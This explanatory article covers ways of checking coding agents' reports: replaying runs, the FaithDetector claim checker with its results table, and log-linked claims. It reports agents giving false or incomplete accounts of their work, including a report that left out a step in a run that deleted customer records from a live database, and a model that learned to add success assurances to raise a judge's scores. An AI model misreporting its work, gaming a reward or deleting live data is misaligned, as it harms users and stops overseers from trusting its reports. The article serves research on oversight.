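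Those two sentences show which actions made a difference and identify the step that the agent's report left out. The program could also swap the lines in the settings file and run more replays to test why the agent opened the live database. The result would be only as reliable as the copy of the environment.

Replaying a coding agent also costs much more than simulating driving, because it means paying for a large model to repeat what may be hours of work. CEMA ran its simulations on an ordinary desktop computer, and most of its scenarios lasted a few seconds. AXIS had at most five vehicles to consider, whereas a long agent run may have hundreds of actions, and a language model would have to decide which of them to test. None of these three studies tried its method on runs of that length.

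### Checking the report against the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a coding agent's finished report without replaying the work. It reads the report alongside the record of the work, picks out the claims that can be checked, and looks for evidence for or against each one. Four categories of false claim that the researchers had found earlier, such as overstated success, guide its search. It then labels each claim as faithful or unfaithful and quotes the passages it relied on.

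They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. As a baseline, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. In one report, an agent said a list had infinite scrolling, but users actually had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector, unlike the baseline, caught the error.

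FaithDetector may do better than the baseline partly because the researchers who labelled the test claims also wrote the categories that guide it. The baseline had no such guide to what they would count as unfaithful. Even so, FaithDetector seems far more reliable than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's failed claim checker.

Running a large model over every report costs money, but so do false claims. When users challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

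Agents could make their claims easier to check by linking each one to a log entry. In a study cited by Yang and colleagues, Hasan and Biswas recommend tying status reports to records of commands, file changes and checks on the system's state. The claim "I ran the tests" would then link to the command and its output, and ordinary software could confirm that the entry exists.

### Why a log can confirm an action but not its effect

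In the database run, the agent reported that "the deletion command removed customer records". If it linked this claim to the deletion in the log, the claim would pass. The log can't show what would have happened with the other database, and the checker would have no reason to flag the step missing from the report, since every claim in the report is supported.

FaithDetector can flag causal claims that go beyond the evidence, such as an agent's statement of a suspected cause of silent audio as fact. That claim was unsupported, but it could still have been correct, and flagging it doesn't show what caused the silence. Checking therefore settles whether an action happened as described, but at most shows that a claim about its effect is unproven. Where an agent's guesses about causes are often wrong, it may be better to delete them from its report, as Arslan did with agents' suspicions.

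FaithDetector is the only method here with results from real working sessions, some of them long. Yang and colleagues do not say whether it becomes less accurate as sessions get longer.

A checker could also supply the reward for training agents to write better reports, but the agents might learn to earn the reward without writing better reports. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the results of agents' actions. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised a judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

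An agent can make some causal claims checkable by running a small experiment as it works. After fixing a bug, it can run the failing test, undo the fix and run the test again. If the failure comes back, the log contains the outcome with and without the fix, and a checker can confirm that the fix made the difference. This adds two test runs to the job. The method works only for actions the agent can safely undo, which excludes deleting a live database that has no backup.
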